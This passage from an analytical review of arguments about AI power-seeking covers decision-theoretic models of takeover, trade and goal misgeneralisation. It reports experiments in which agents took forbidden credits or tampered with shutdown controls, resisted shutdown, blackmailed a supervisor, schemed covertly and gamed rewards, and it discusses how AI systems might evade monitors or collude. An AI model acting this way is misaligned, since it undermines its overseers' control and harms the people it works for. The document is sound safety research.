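| $r/(r+0.001)$ | 0.909 | 0.999 | 91% |

All three agents always prefer more resources to fewer, so the value claim is true of each of them. But the agent in the top row should gamble even if its chance of success is only one in fifty, while the agent in the bottom row should refuse even if its chance is 90%. Arbital's condition for wanting every joule of energy is that for every plan there is a better one that uses more. Under this condition the gains from more energy never stop, but when an attempt could fail, we also need to know how fast those gains shrink.

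An agent can also have one goal that a takeover would help and others that it would hinder. Carlsmith imagines that you want to make a single paperclip and also to spend the next week with your family. Taking over the world would make you completely certain of the paperclip, but you would have to leave home for a month of hacking and building. Staying home and being slightly less sure of the paperclip is easily the better plan, even if you have no moral objection to taking over. A sufficiently powerful agent might be able to take over without leaving home, but that means assuming it has even more power.

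### What success and failure would really be like

We can easily overestimate $V_{\text{success}}$ if we imagine that an agent gains power while everything else stays the same, as we do when we ask about a local advantage. The agent can only choose among the results that are actually available. In Carlsmith's example, you might be glad if someone handed you the keys to a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but if you could only take it by bombing it flat, you would get a wasteland. A defender could reply that a superintelligence would find a way to take the kingdom intact, but this again assumes that it has even greater powers.

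His 2025 essay describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but if she did, she would have to move abroad and live under a false name. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her present life is worth 0.7 to her, the same life with the money 0.95, and life on the run with the money 0.75. If the attempt fails, she is equally likely to go unnoticed and keep her present life or to be caught by the police, which is worth 0.1, so failure is worth 0.4 on average.

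If she assumed she could keep her present life, she would calculate that she needed a 55% chance of success. But she would have to go on the run, so she needs 86%, even before we count any dislike of lying and stealing. The money is equally useful to her in both calculations. Stealing it differs from having it mostly because of what would happen to the rest of her life.

Saying that an AI system "could" take power doesn't mean it would be likely to succeed. You could perhaps rob the local drug store and get away with it, even if you would probably be caught. Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" only if it is very likely to succeed, because only then can the agent more or less ignore what happens if it fails. Ease isn't quite the same as having many routes to power, although he expects the two to go together. An agent with a single, nearly certain route has little reason to worry about failure,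 but may still find that route unacceptable.

Whether a superintelligent agent could easily take over depends partly on who else is around. Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the first such agent would have an overwhelming lead if AI progress were very fast. He also expects slightly weaker AI systems to have strengthened computer security by then and to be helping people monitor the new agent. Still, his best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could break through today's best efforts to contain it.

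AI systems too weak to take over alone might have to cooperate and share the gains. If ten systems with different goals split the world equally, one that values resources in proportion to their amount gains only a tenth as much as it would alone. The systems would also need to trust one another and avoid detection while they planned. Carlsmith asks why they would prefer this deal to one that left people with a real share of power. But he thinks that people who rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems will probably be vulnerable to such a deal, even if no single system could take over alone.

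### Trade and other alternatives

In the comments on Carlsmith's 2024 post, Matthew Barnett objects that the framework misses his main reason for worrying less about takeover. An AI system that wants paperclips could ask for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of them. He argues that war would be wasteful and risky. Other agents would fight back, including AI systems that cared nothing for people but stood to lose from the takeover, and somebody might expose the plot before it was ready. Barnett also doubts that AI systems would unite against people, and expects any large war to have people and AI systems on both sides.

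Daniel Kokotajlo answers that this is an objection to the premise that takeover would be easy. He is right about most of the items on Barnett's list, since resistance, exposure and defeat are all reasons why a takeover would be hard. But Barnett's central point is that even a takeover that is certain to succeed can leave the agent one paperclip worse off than trade would have. Barnett adds that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over a compromise may also shrink, so even a small drawback could make takeover a bad plan.

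The weakness of Barnett's argument is that a takeover may be worth far more than trade to an agent with open-ended goals. An enormous number of paperclips could still be a tiny fraction of what the agent could make with all the resources. In the table of shares above, the agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would give up a peaceful 1% share for any chance above 1% of taking everything. Barnett says trade and diplomacy suit agents with at least some risk aversion, but how much they need depends on the share they could get by trading. The agent with square-root values is also risk-averse, but would still gamble at odds of one in nine.

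Barnett thinks that the argument for violent takeover applies too widely. Almost nobody else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. This is good evidence that conflicting goals don't automatically lead to violence. It is weaker evidence about an agent far more capable than everyone it trades with. As Carlsmith said in reply to Pinker, most people face rivals about as capable as they are. An agent that could take its trading partners' goods at no risk has less reason to pay for them.

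An AI system that gets very rich through lawful trade has also gained power, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. Barnett's argument is mainly about which route to power is best. Kokotajlo points out that people could lose control without an illegal war. He imagines AI systems spreading an ideology so compelling that people willingly starve to feed the robot economy, or getting politicians to legalise factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. Barnett would count the boiling oceans as violent, but he concedes that his argument doesn't cover a peaceful takeover in which people hand over control voluntarily.

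Another commenter, RobertM, doubts that the benign alternative would be worth much to a misaligned AI system. He expects its values to overlap so little with ours that almost nothing we would allow it to do would satisfy it, and he doesn't think people could credibly promise it a share of the future for cooperating. If we set the value of both the alternative and failure to 0 in the data centre example, the agent has almost nothing to lose, and the break-even chance of success is only about 1%.

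Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can change the alternative to seeking power. They might make an AI system more content with its ordinary situation, and he thinks there may be moral reasons to do so. They can also make power harder to get, or make the available kind of power less attractive. In principle they could also make failure worse for the system, but he urges great caution about that for ethical and practical reasons. He compares this mix to crime prevention, where we lock our doors and also teach children that stealing is wrong.

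Like Yudkowsky and Soares, RobertM expects a capable system to look harmless while it gradually improves its position, so "benign" is an awkward label for everything other than an immediate takeover. If waiting raises the chance of success, the agent can value waiting highly because it leads to a takeover in the end. Trade and ordinary work make people safer only if the agent continues to prefer them to a takeover as its opportunities improve.

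### Whether the price falls with intelligence

People have suggested to Gallow in conversation that acquiring resources and technology would be much less costly for a superintelligent agent than for us, and so the agent would be more willing to do it. He replies that "a cost is something you don't want". Anyone who assumes that the costs would be low is therefore assuming something about the agent's desires. Given the orthogonality thesis, we should be wary of such assumptions. An agent that mainly wants to calculate pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to use people's atoms for something else.

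This is a good reply when the drawback depends on what the agent wants. Suppose the undisturbed translation program is certain that it could seize the data centre, but only by deceiving its operators, which it dislikes by 0.1. Seizing the data centre is then worth 0.85 to it, less than the 0.9 it already has. Greater skill at deception wouldn't change this, because the program is already certain that the deception would work. Finding a way to seize the data centre without deception might help, but the program would still dislike deceiving people just as much.

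The chance that a break-in fails depends on the program's skill, the locks and who is watching, not on the program's desires. In Carlsmith's later version, an agent's capabilities, environment and picture of the world determine which options it has, and its motivations determine how it ranks them. If we go back to a penalty of 0.01 and raise the program's chance of success from 50% to 99%, the value of the attempt rises from 0.565 to about 0.93. The attempt is now better than carrying on, although the program's desires haven't changed.

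An agent's ability determines how much time and energy a break-in takes, but its desires determine how much it minds losing them. If the pi agent wants only as many digits as possible, each hour it spends on the break-in is an hour it can't spend calculating, so a faster break-in means giving up fewer digits. Gallow's opponents are right about agents like this, but they have to assume that the agent doesn't also care how it spends its time.

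Greater intelligence doesn't always make power more worth seeking. An agent's chance of success depends on how it compares with the people and AI systems guarding against it, so an agent that improves only as fast as they do may be no more likely to succeed. Greater ability can also help an agent get more by legitimate means. A better translation program might earn all the computing power it could use, which would leave it little reason to steal any.

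Gallow's reply also makes it harder to argue that seeking power would have serious drawbacks for an agent. If we know nothing about an agent's desires, we have no more reason to think it would dislike seeking power than that it would enjoy it. Tarsney makes this point about agents that might be averse to power-seeking itself. If the aversion could be strong enough, we can no longer be certain that every agent will choose more power, however the options compare. But since an attraction to power-seeking is equally likely, he still expects agents to choose more power on balance.

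The model with random goals supports him. Suppose an agent can have one outcome or a choice among nine, and it is equally likely to dislike or like seeking the choice, by 0.4 in either case. Of the agents that dislike seeking it, 50% do so anyway, and nearly all of those that like it do. Overall, about 75% of agents seek the choice, compared with 90% if none had such likes or dislikes. These likes and dislikes weaken the tendency to seek options, but they don't reverse it unless agents are more likely to dislike power-seeking than to enjoy it.

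### Objections to the means

Training an agent to dislike acts such as lying or killing might make it more likely to dislike them, but how training could produce this dislike depends on the goals agents end up with. Even if an agent does dislike these acts, its dislike might not restrain it. It might want power so much that it lies or kills anyway, or it might find a route to power that avoids what it dislikes.

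Carlsmith thinks the classic argument relies mostly on the system finding a way around its rules, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. A system with a firm rule against lying might mislead people in a way that doesn't meet its own definition of a lie. A system that refuses to kill might design a successor without that refusal. It might even remove its own objection to killing if it would rather not have it, as a person might seek treatment for a phobia.

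The more routes to taking over an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one avoids all its objections. If each route had an independent 90% chance of involving something the agent would never do, an agent with one route would have a 10% chance of having an acceptable one, and an agent with fifty would have a more than 99% chance. Real routes aren't independent, because most of them probably involve deceiving somebody. A single strong objection to deception could block many of them at once.

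This is why Carlsmith thinks that even fairly crude training might restrain an AI system that could take over only by particular methods, such as hacking data centres and lying to people. Developers could discourage those methods without anticipating every possible plan. In his later version, he suggests that the problem may not be so hard even for more capable systems, if developers can control what a system objects to. They could then make it object to manipulation, hacking and anything else that people wouldn't approve of at the time, and add a direct objection to taking over.

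An AI system that objected to everything that might increase its power wouldn't be useful. To run a company, for example, it has to be willing to win customers, raise money and outdo competitors. It must accept these kinds of power and refuse others, such as control over the people who might want to replace it. Developers need to make its objection broad enough to cover every way of gaining the power it should refuse, but not so broad that it won't compete.

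## Which goals agents will have

An AI system that runs a company will refuse the wrong kinds of power only if training gives it goals that make it refuse. Many of the formal results instead describe agents with random goals, though the philosophers who prove them don't claim that real agents are like that. Gallow thinks it is fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it might have wanted. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real agents' goals will be random or close to random.

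What we can infer from their results about a real agent therefore depends on how much training narrows its goals. It also depends on what the agent could care about in the first place, especially whether it could care how an outcome came about.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow finds that random desires give an agent no general reason to seek most of the things on Bostrom's list, while Tarsney finds that random agents tend to prefer more power. The two describe outcomes differently and ask about different choices, so their findings are not directly opposed.

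Suppose the town offers an AI agent one of two jobs. As an adviser, it could secure either the park or the library, and as head of the planning office it could secure either of those or the car park. If these three buildings are the only outcomes, heading the office ranks higher by Tarsney's inclusion, so that job can't be worse for the agent, whatever the agent wants.

The guarantee assumes that a park is the same outcome whichever job the agent took. Gallow questions this using a pair of terms adapted from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world" decision, two different acts could lead to the same outcome, but in a "grand world" decision they can't, because the description of an outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about. As a grand world decision, the town's offer has five possible outcomes instead of three, since a park that the agent recommended is different from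 a park that it ordered. The head of the office can't get any of the outcomes that the adviser could get, and an agent that likes parks but hates being in charge should stay an adviser.

If we draw the five utilities independently from the same bell curve, the agent's favourite is one of the office's three outcomes with probability 3/5. Most random agents still take the office, but the other 40% would do worse there than as advisers, whereas none would in the small world. Of Tarsney's four rankings, only permuted inclusion can still apply, and it implies only that a random agent is at least as likely to take the office as to turn it down.

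Gallow's even odds apply to one-off choices. Suppose an agent must choose now between recommending a park and ordering a car park. Each act has one outcome, and an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. This is true even in small worlds, so the even odds don't depend on describing outcomes in great detail. Tarsney wouldn't say that either act gives the agent more power, since each offers a single lottery. Gallow's theorems are therefore consistent with Tarsney's.

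The description of outcomes still matters a great deal. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either choose any outcome with certainty or take a gamble that might lead to any of them. In a small world, no desires make the gamble better than every sure thing, because the agent could pick its favourite outcome. In a grand world, the agent might prefer the gamble because it enjoys not knowing what is coming. Gallow proves that in a grand world, for any act, infinitely many possible desires make that act the agent's single best choice.

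He points out that much of the formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, assumes small worlds. He thinks grand worlds should be used to predict what a superintelligence would do, because real agents live in the real world with all its detail, where the pi agent, for instance, might prefer not to be interrupted.

He is right that we shouldn't rule this out. But a grand world only allows an agent to care how it gets a result, and the agent may care a lot or very little. Few goals are like Gallow's random desires, which treat a recommended park and an ordered one as unrelated. If developers reward a chess program only for winning, it will probably care very little about how it wins, so a small world describes it well. If they train an assistant to be useful and also penalize it for lying, it may care whether it lies to get a result, and a small world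 leaves that out.

Many agents will be somewhere in between. Take the small budget that can raise one outcome's probability to 0.5 and the large one that can raise it to 0.8. For an agent that cares only about the outcomes, the large budget is worth more by

$$0.45\,\big(u_{\max}-\bar{u}\big)$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the utility of its favourite outcome and $\bar{u}$ is the average utility of all three. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the difference is 0.225. An agent that also cares how it gets the money will still take the large budget unless it dislikes the method by more than that. Small-world results are therefore a good guide to agents that care mostly about results, and a poor guide to agents with strong feelings about means.

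### Agents that dislike seeking power

An agent may also dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that it is just as likely to be attracted to power-seeking. That is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about, but developers train AI systems with some idea of what they want from them, and few want a system that enjoys taking control.

Some people say that human beings seek power because evolution often rewarded it, and that AI systems won't share this history. Carlsmith thinks simple versions of this objection ignore instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on evolution. A stronger version is that developers, unlike evolution, can actively try to prevent unintended power-seeking, and that if they do, it may not be very hard to train systems to avoid it.

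We can test how much this matters by varying the share of agents that dislike power-seeking in the earlier model, where an agent can have either one outcome or a choice among nine. The other agents like power-seeking as much as these dislike it. The table gives the percentage of all agents that seek the choice.

| Agents that dislike seeking the choice | Strength 0.4 | Strength 0.8 | Strength 0.95 |
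|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 56% | 50% |
| 90% | 55% | 20% | 11% |
| 100% | 50% | 11% | 1% |

The top row represents ignorance, and it supports Tarsney because at least half of the agents seek the choice, however strong their likes and dislikes are. The other rows represent training that pushes agents in one direction, which can bring the share below half. But if every agent has only a mild dislike of 0.4 for seeking the choice, half of them still seek it. And if training gives 90% of agents a very strong dislike but leaves the other 10% with a liking, nearly all of the power-seeking comes from that 10%.

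Tarsney's reply doesn't apply to agents that people have successfully trained to dislike power. He acknowledges that real agents might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. His argument for concern requires only that nobody can be extremely confident, before deploying a new system, that training has removed a tendency most goals would produce. He adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

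Developers can penalise only the misbehaviour they notice. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that penalties for misbehaviour can also reward subtler misbehaviour. A system that knows enough about its training to predict what its supervisors will notice could limit its misbehaviour to what they would miss. A crude version of this can arise without any understanding. In one experiment they cite, simulated organisms evolved to detect when they were being tested, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it after the test.

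Training an agent not to seek power could make it dislike power, or only dislike getting caught. In either case, it won't try to take over a data centre while its operators are watching. The difference appears when the agent has a good chance of succeeding unnoticed, and developers can't safely run many tests that give it such a chance.

### Whether an agent is lucky to have good goals

Turner and colleagues count how many ways of reshuffling an agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that this count is "motivationally inert", meaning that it has no bearing on what an agent will do, because an agent acts on its actual values rather than a reshuffled version of them.

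He thinks the worry must be about which values an agent happens to end up with. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, but most ways of swapping those values between states would make it carry on. If the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values, perhaps through a slightly different design or a different training environment, developers who train many such agents should expect many to resist shutdown.

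Thorstad denies that an agent's values for two outcomes could easily have been swapped. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The objection is that with different parents, genes and upbringing, he might have valued robbing her at 1 and helping her at −100. He accepts that a few people may have had values like that, but says that "it is by more than the grace of God" that he isn't one of them.

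Listing more crimes he could commit doesn't put the old lady in more danger. Suppose he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500. The four values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and helping her comes out best in only six of them. Counting reshufflings would therefore wrongly lower the chance that he helps to 25%, from 50% when robbery was the only alternative.

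This is a good objection to treating the share of reshufflings as a probability. We can use symmetry to represent ignorance, but we aren't ignorant about people like Thorstad. We have seen many people pass old ladies in the street, and we know roughly how parents and schools teach children not to rob people. To extend the argument to AI agents, Thorstad has to assume that training shapes their values about as reliably as upbringing shapes ours.

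Thorstad does assume something like this. He says that a superintelligent agent would need "far less than perfect" moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. An agent could surely reach that conclusion, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, it could also understand that people would be better off if it shut down and still not want to shut down. Thorstad's good behaviour depends on his caring about old ladies as well as knowing that robbery is wrong.

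### Goals that fit the training equally well

Even good training covers only some situations. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what happens if training determines an agent's goal in those situations but leaves it open in others. They call a goal "training-compatible" if everything the trained agent does in the training situations is optimal for that goal.

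Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent would earn the reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar apply this idea to an agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to anything it met in training. It can shut down and collect the reward of the shutdown state once. Or it can go on to other new states, some of which it can visit again and again. Suppose that by some training-compatible goal, shutting down is best. Now swap the reward of the shutdown state with the reward of a state $s$ that the agent can revisit. Going on becomes better than shutting down as long as

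$$\sum_{t\geq 1}\gamma^{\,t-1}P(s_t=s)\;>\;1$$

The left side is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to $s$, with later visits counting for less. If the agent can reach $s$ in $k$ steps and then stay there, the sum is $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, this exceeds 1 if the agent can reach $s$ within 22 steps, but when $\gamma$ is 0.5, the agent has to reach it in one. A patient agent can therefore make up for reaching $s$ late by visiting it often.

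The swap changes the rewards only of states that the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one. If $n$ states meet the condition, every compatible goal that favours shutdown corresponds to $n$ different ones that don't. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the training-compatible goals. With nine such states, that is 90%.

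This partly answers Thorstad. Training may have given the agent excellent values about every situation it has met, and the reshuffling changes only the part of its goal that training didn't touch. But the result is about avoiding shutdown, and like the theorems it builds on, it doesn't show that the agent would seek resources or control over people.

It also rests on a list of assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar set out themselves and would like others to relax:

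- the agent learns a goal during training;
- which compatible goal it learns is random;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the agent is patient enough, in the sense of the condition above;
- it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

Some of these assumptions matter more than they seem to. If rewards can be negative, an agent can have a reason to prefer shutdown. For example, an agent that loses a point at every step stops losing points once it is shut down. The last assumption describes a drastic change, but a translation program that moves to a new client will still meet many familiar sentences, and its trained values for those will limit how its goal can vary.

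The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the hardest to accept, and CoinRun is evidence against it. Training leaves the rewards in the new levels completely open, so the compatible goals include some that would send the agent to the middle of the level or have it jump up and down on the spot. If the agent had learned a compatible goal at random, it would have been surprising to see it run to the end of the level. It ran there because it extended a pattern from its training, though the pattern was the wrong one.

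This supports Thorstad's view that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which goal an agent will have. It doesn't support his optimism, since the agent still missed the coin. A defender of Krakovna and Kramar can also say that their conclusion may hold without the random choice of goal. An agent has to keep running whether it wants to reach the end of the level or get the coin. But this is the informal argument for self-preservation again, so it again depends on how far ahead the goal reaches and what resisting shutdown would put at risk.

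*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control over AI systems, calls Krakovna and Kramar's result "analytic, not experimental". It says they replace the idealisation that the agent is optimal with the idealisation that it learns a goal compatible with its training. It says it is still an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It also says these results are subject to Turner's warning that trained systems may not be trying to get reward at all.

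### How training goes wrong

The evidence that training produces unintended goals is stronger than the evidence that it produces random ones. One cause of unintended goals is a mis-specified reward, which doesn't match what the developers want. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that people trained to grab a ball with a claw by giving feedback on what they saw through a camera. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and lost reward for every dry one it could see. It avoided losing reward by putting a bucket over its head, which blocked its view of the tomatoes.

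Another cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the rewards are correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from them. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that had to collect keys to open boxes. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was always sensible. When the researchers made keys outnumber boxes, the agent went on skilfully collecting keys it had no use for.

Pursuing the wrong goal is different from a failure of ability, in which a system becomes clumsy in new surroundings. Suppose an agent uses one internal model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy, but they also help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively if its judgements are off. Progress in AI could therefore fix most clumsiness and still make a wrong goal more harmful.

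Thorstad doesn't deny that training will sometimes go wrong like this, but he expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. A simple agent in a game may learn to pursue keys for their own sake, but a language model trained on text about nearly every area of human life can explain why hoarding useless keys is a mistake. The broader training probably rules out many silly goals. Ngo and colleagues' point is about the errors that remain, so both claims could be true. The overall danger would then depend on whether errors shrink faster than systems' ability to act on them grows.

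Trained systems may not have goals in the required sense. Ngo and colleagues say that a system plans towards goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. They find some of the ingredients in existing systems. For example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned human concepts such as king safety. But they call it an open question how far systems without a separate planning component do anything like this.

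### How wrong a goal must be

Thorstad thinks that defenders of the catastrophic pursuit claim often rely on what he calls the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that people will soon build and use many kinds of misaligned agents, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Its second premise is that misaligned agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity if they succeeded. Its conclusion is that many agents would seek that much power.

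He objects that the two premises are both plausible only if "misaligned" means something different in each. An agent that values people's drinking green tea slightly more than it should has undesirable goals, and it would not be surprising if developers built many agents with errors of that size. But nobody expects such agents to overthrow governments. The second premise is plausible only if the misalignment is severe, and the first premise then needs much more evidence.

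He suggests two kinds of error that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent minds some kinds of human disempowerment much less than it should. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss to people. If $D$ measures how bad the agent thinks disempowerment is, $g$ is the value it gives to each unit of what it wants, and $N$ is how many extra units it could get by disempowering people, then it would accept the trade, risk and effort aside, when

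$$N\,g>D$$

Underweighting makes $D$ too small. Swamping makes $Ng$ too large, and it can happen even if $D$ is exactly right.

An error that leads to swamping may look small. Suppose an agent sets $D$ at 1,000 points and values each extra cup of green tea at a millionth of a point. An agent that runs one tea shop will never come close to 1,000 points. But if the value of each cup never falls, more than a billion extra cups are worth more to it than human freedom. Thorstad's example is harmless only if the agent's liking for tea levels off, or if the agent never gets the chance to sell that much. He could reasonably answer that good training would produce a liking that levels off, but developers who watched the agent run the shop would have little evidence of whether it had.

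Thorstad doubts that errors will be severe mainly because language models already understand a good deal about morality. In a scenario from Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with that one aim and to say whether it would consider doing this. It replied that it would not, and that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

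This answers Russell's scenario as told. The scenario depends on a machine that takes a badly worded instruction literally, and GPT-4o didn't. But the errors Ngo and colleagues describe arise earlier, when a badly chosen reward shapes a system's goals before anyone gives it an instruction. The agent with the claw, for example, went wrong without being given a badly worded instruction. A system that understands instructions perfectly could still have the wrong goal.

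Asking a system what it would do is also a weak test of its goals. A system that cared about people would say it wouldn't give them cancer, but so would a system that cared only about getting through its training and knew what the questioner hoped to hear. Thorstad himself lists this among the reasons bad goals might be hard to detect, since a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it knew what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what it would do when working in a laboratory under a deadline.

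He also argues that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to the severity that the catastrophic pursuit claim requires, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. That fairly describes the keys and the coin, but it applies less well to systems built since GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model even when he used it. Later systems can work on their own for long periods, with tools and access to other computers. Their behaviour when a rule stops them from finishing a task is a better test of his argument than what GPT-4o said it would do.

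## What tests and incidents with AI agents show

In one of the more careful tests so far, AI agents mostly obeyed rules that stopped them from finishing a task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven kinds of office work in simulated computer systems. One job was to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and another was to save a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Every job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or tampering with the shutdown controls. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

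This figure is evidence about whether agents actually seek resources and survival, but it doesn't show whether the shortcut was their best option or whether they took it because it was useful. To find out more, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran eight versions of every job.

### Why agents took the shortcut

Each version had 210 runs. Some of the counts below follow from the differences between versions that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

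| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, but somebody is watching | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but the rule is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
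| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two versions with a permitted shortcut are the best evidence that usefulness matters. The agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. If they had taken shortcuts out of habit, or because they misunderstood the rules, they should have taken the useless one more often.

Even so, agents passed up a useful, permitted shortcut in more than 90% of runs. They rarely needed it, because the official route worked in about 96% of the runs where it was open. When the official route was blocked, use of the shortcut rose to 17.6% of runs, the largest change in the experiment.

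Blocking the official route made the agents' alternative worse, but it also made the shortcut more useful. Extra credits only save a little effort when an agent can balance the budget without them, but an agent that can't needs them to succeed. The local advantage and the all-things-considered benefit therefore rose together, and we can't tell which the agents responded to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn that the size of the effect depends on how these particular jobs work.

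Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, but the official route was still open in those versions. Higher stakes make success more valuable by either route, so they give an agent little new reason to prefer the forbidden one. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents ignore the stakes. A better test would raise the stakes and block the official route at the same time, which none of the eight versions did.

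All ten models could take the shortcut, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In one job with a blocked route, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team, saying that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished. The credits would have helped both models, but only GPT-5.5 followed the rule, as in Thorstad's example of the bank he wouldn't rob.

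Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed what the agents did and wrote in all 86 cases, with help from a model. In 83, the shortcut clearly served the job, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with a blocked route. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem. The reporting option is a simple way to improve the alternative to seeking power, because it gives the agent something acceptable to do instead.

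These results support a modest version of the pursuit claim, that some agents sometimes break a rule to get something because it helps with their task. They don't show that agents with very different final goals would all do this, since every agent was doing a job somebody had just assigned it.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Other researchers have tested self-preservation directly. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

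The models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept being shut down. When Schlatter and colleagues added that instruction, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% after they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions further. They counted a run as compliant only if the model accepted the shutdown immediately, so a model that first tried to save its answers counted as resisting.

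| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, and allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown matters more than solving the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems; the shutdown comes only after you finish | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. An agent that valued its own survival should resist harder when somebody plans to wipe and replace it, and should still resist after finishing its work. Gemini did neither in 1,000 runs of each version. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini. The team concluded that the original behaviour came from unclear instructions about which goal took priority, and that the experiment was a poor test for a survival drive. They said a mild preference for survival might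 still exist, hidden by the much larger effect of the wording.

A critic replied that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task, and that the clearer instruction only gives the model a stronger reason to allow shutdown. A member of the team answered that resisting shutdown for a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and much easier to control, because developers can write in the prompt that shutdown comes first.

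They were partly arguing about different things. The critic is right that an agent doesn't have to want survival for its own sake to resist shutdown. But Gemini didn't resist once it had finished the problems, much like Russell's coffee robot after its delivery. The experiments are therefore evidence that agents pursue survival as a means to an assigned task, but hardly any evidence that they pursue it as a final goal. How reassuring that is depends on whether developers can anticipate every conflict that needs an instruction in the prompt.

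The experiments are also weak evidence about what agents would give up to survive, because resisting had no obvious drawback. It took little time and hurt nobody. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives this as one reason not to infer much about catastrophes from the experiments. Another is that most of the resistance after clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

In another well-known test, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model was willing to harm somebody, so this test is better evidence than the maths problems that an objection to the means won't always stop an agent. But the scenario was dramatic and included a convenient secret, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues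 note that in this line of experiments, models behaved differently depending on whether they thought they were being tested.

### Assigned goals, training and other models

How readily an agent misbehaves depends heavily on the goal in its instructions. *SchemeArena* (2026) measured how often agents schemed, meaning they covertly worked towards ends their users wouldn't approve of. Adding an explicit long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Putting the agents under pressure as well raised it little further. This result fits Carlsmith's requirement that a goal reach far enough into the future for power to be useful, though the models may also have taken the explicit goal as a hint about what the researchers wanted to see.

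These rates aren't comparable with the 5.1% from the office jobs, because the two tests counted different behaviour in different settings. But both tests suggest that agents respond more to their goal and how they could achieve it than to being told that the goal is very important.

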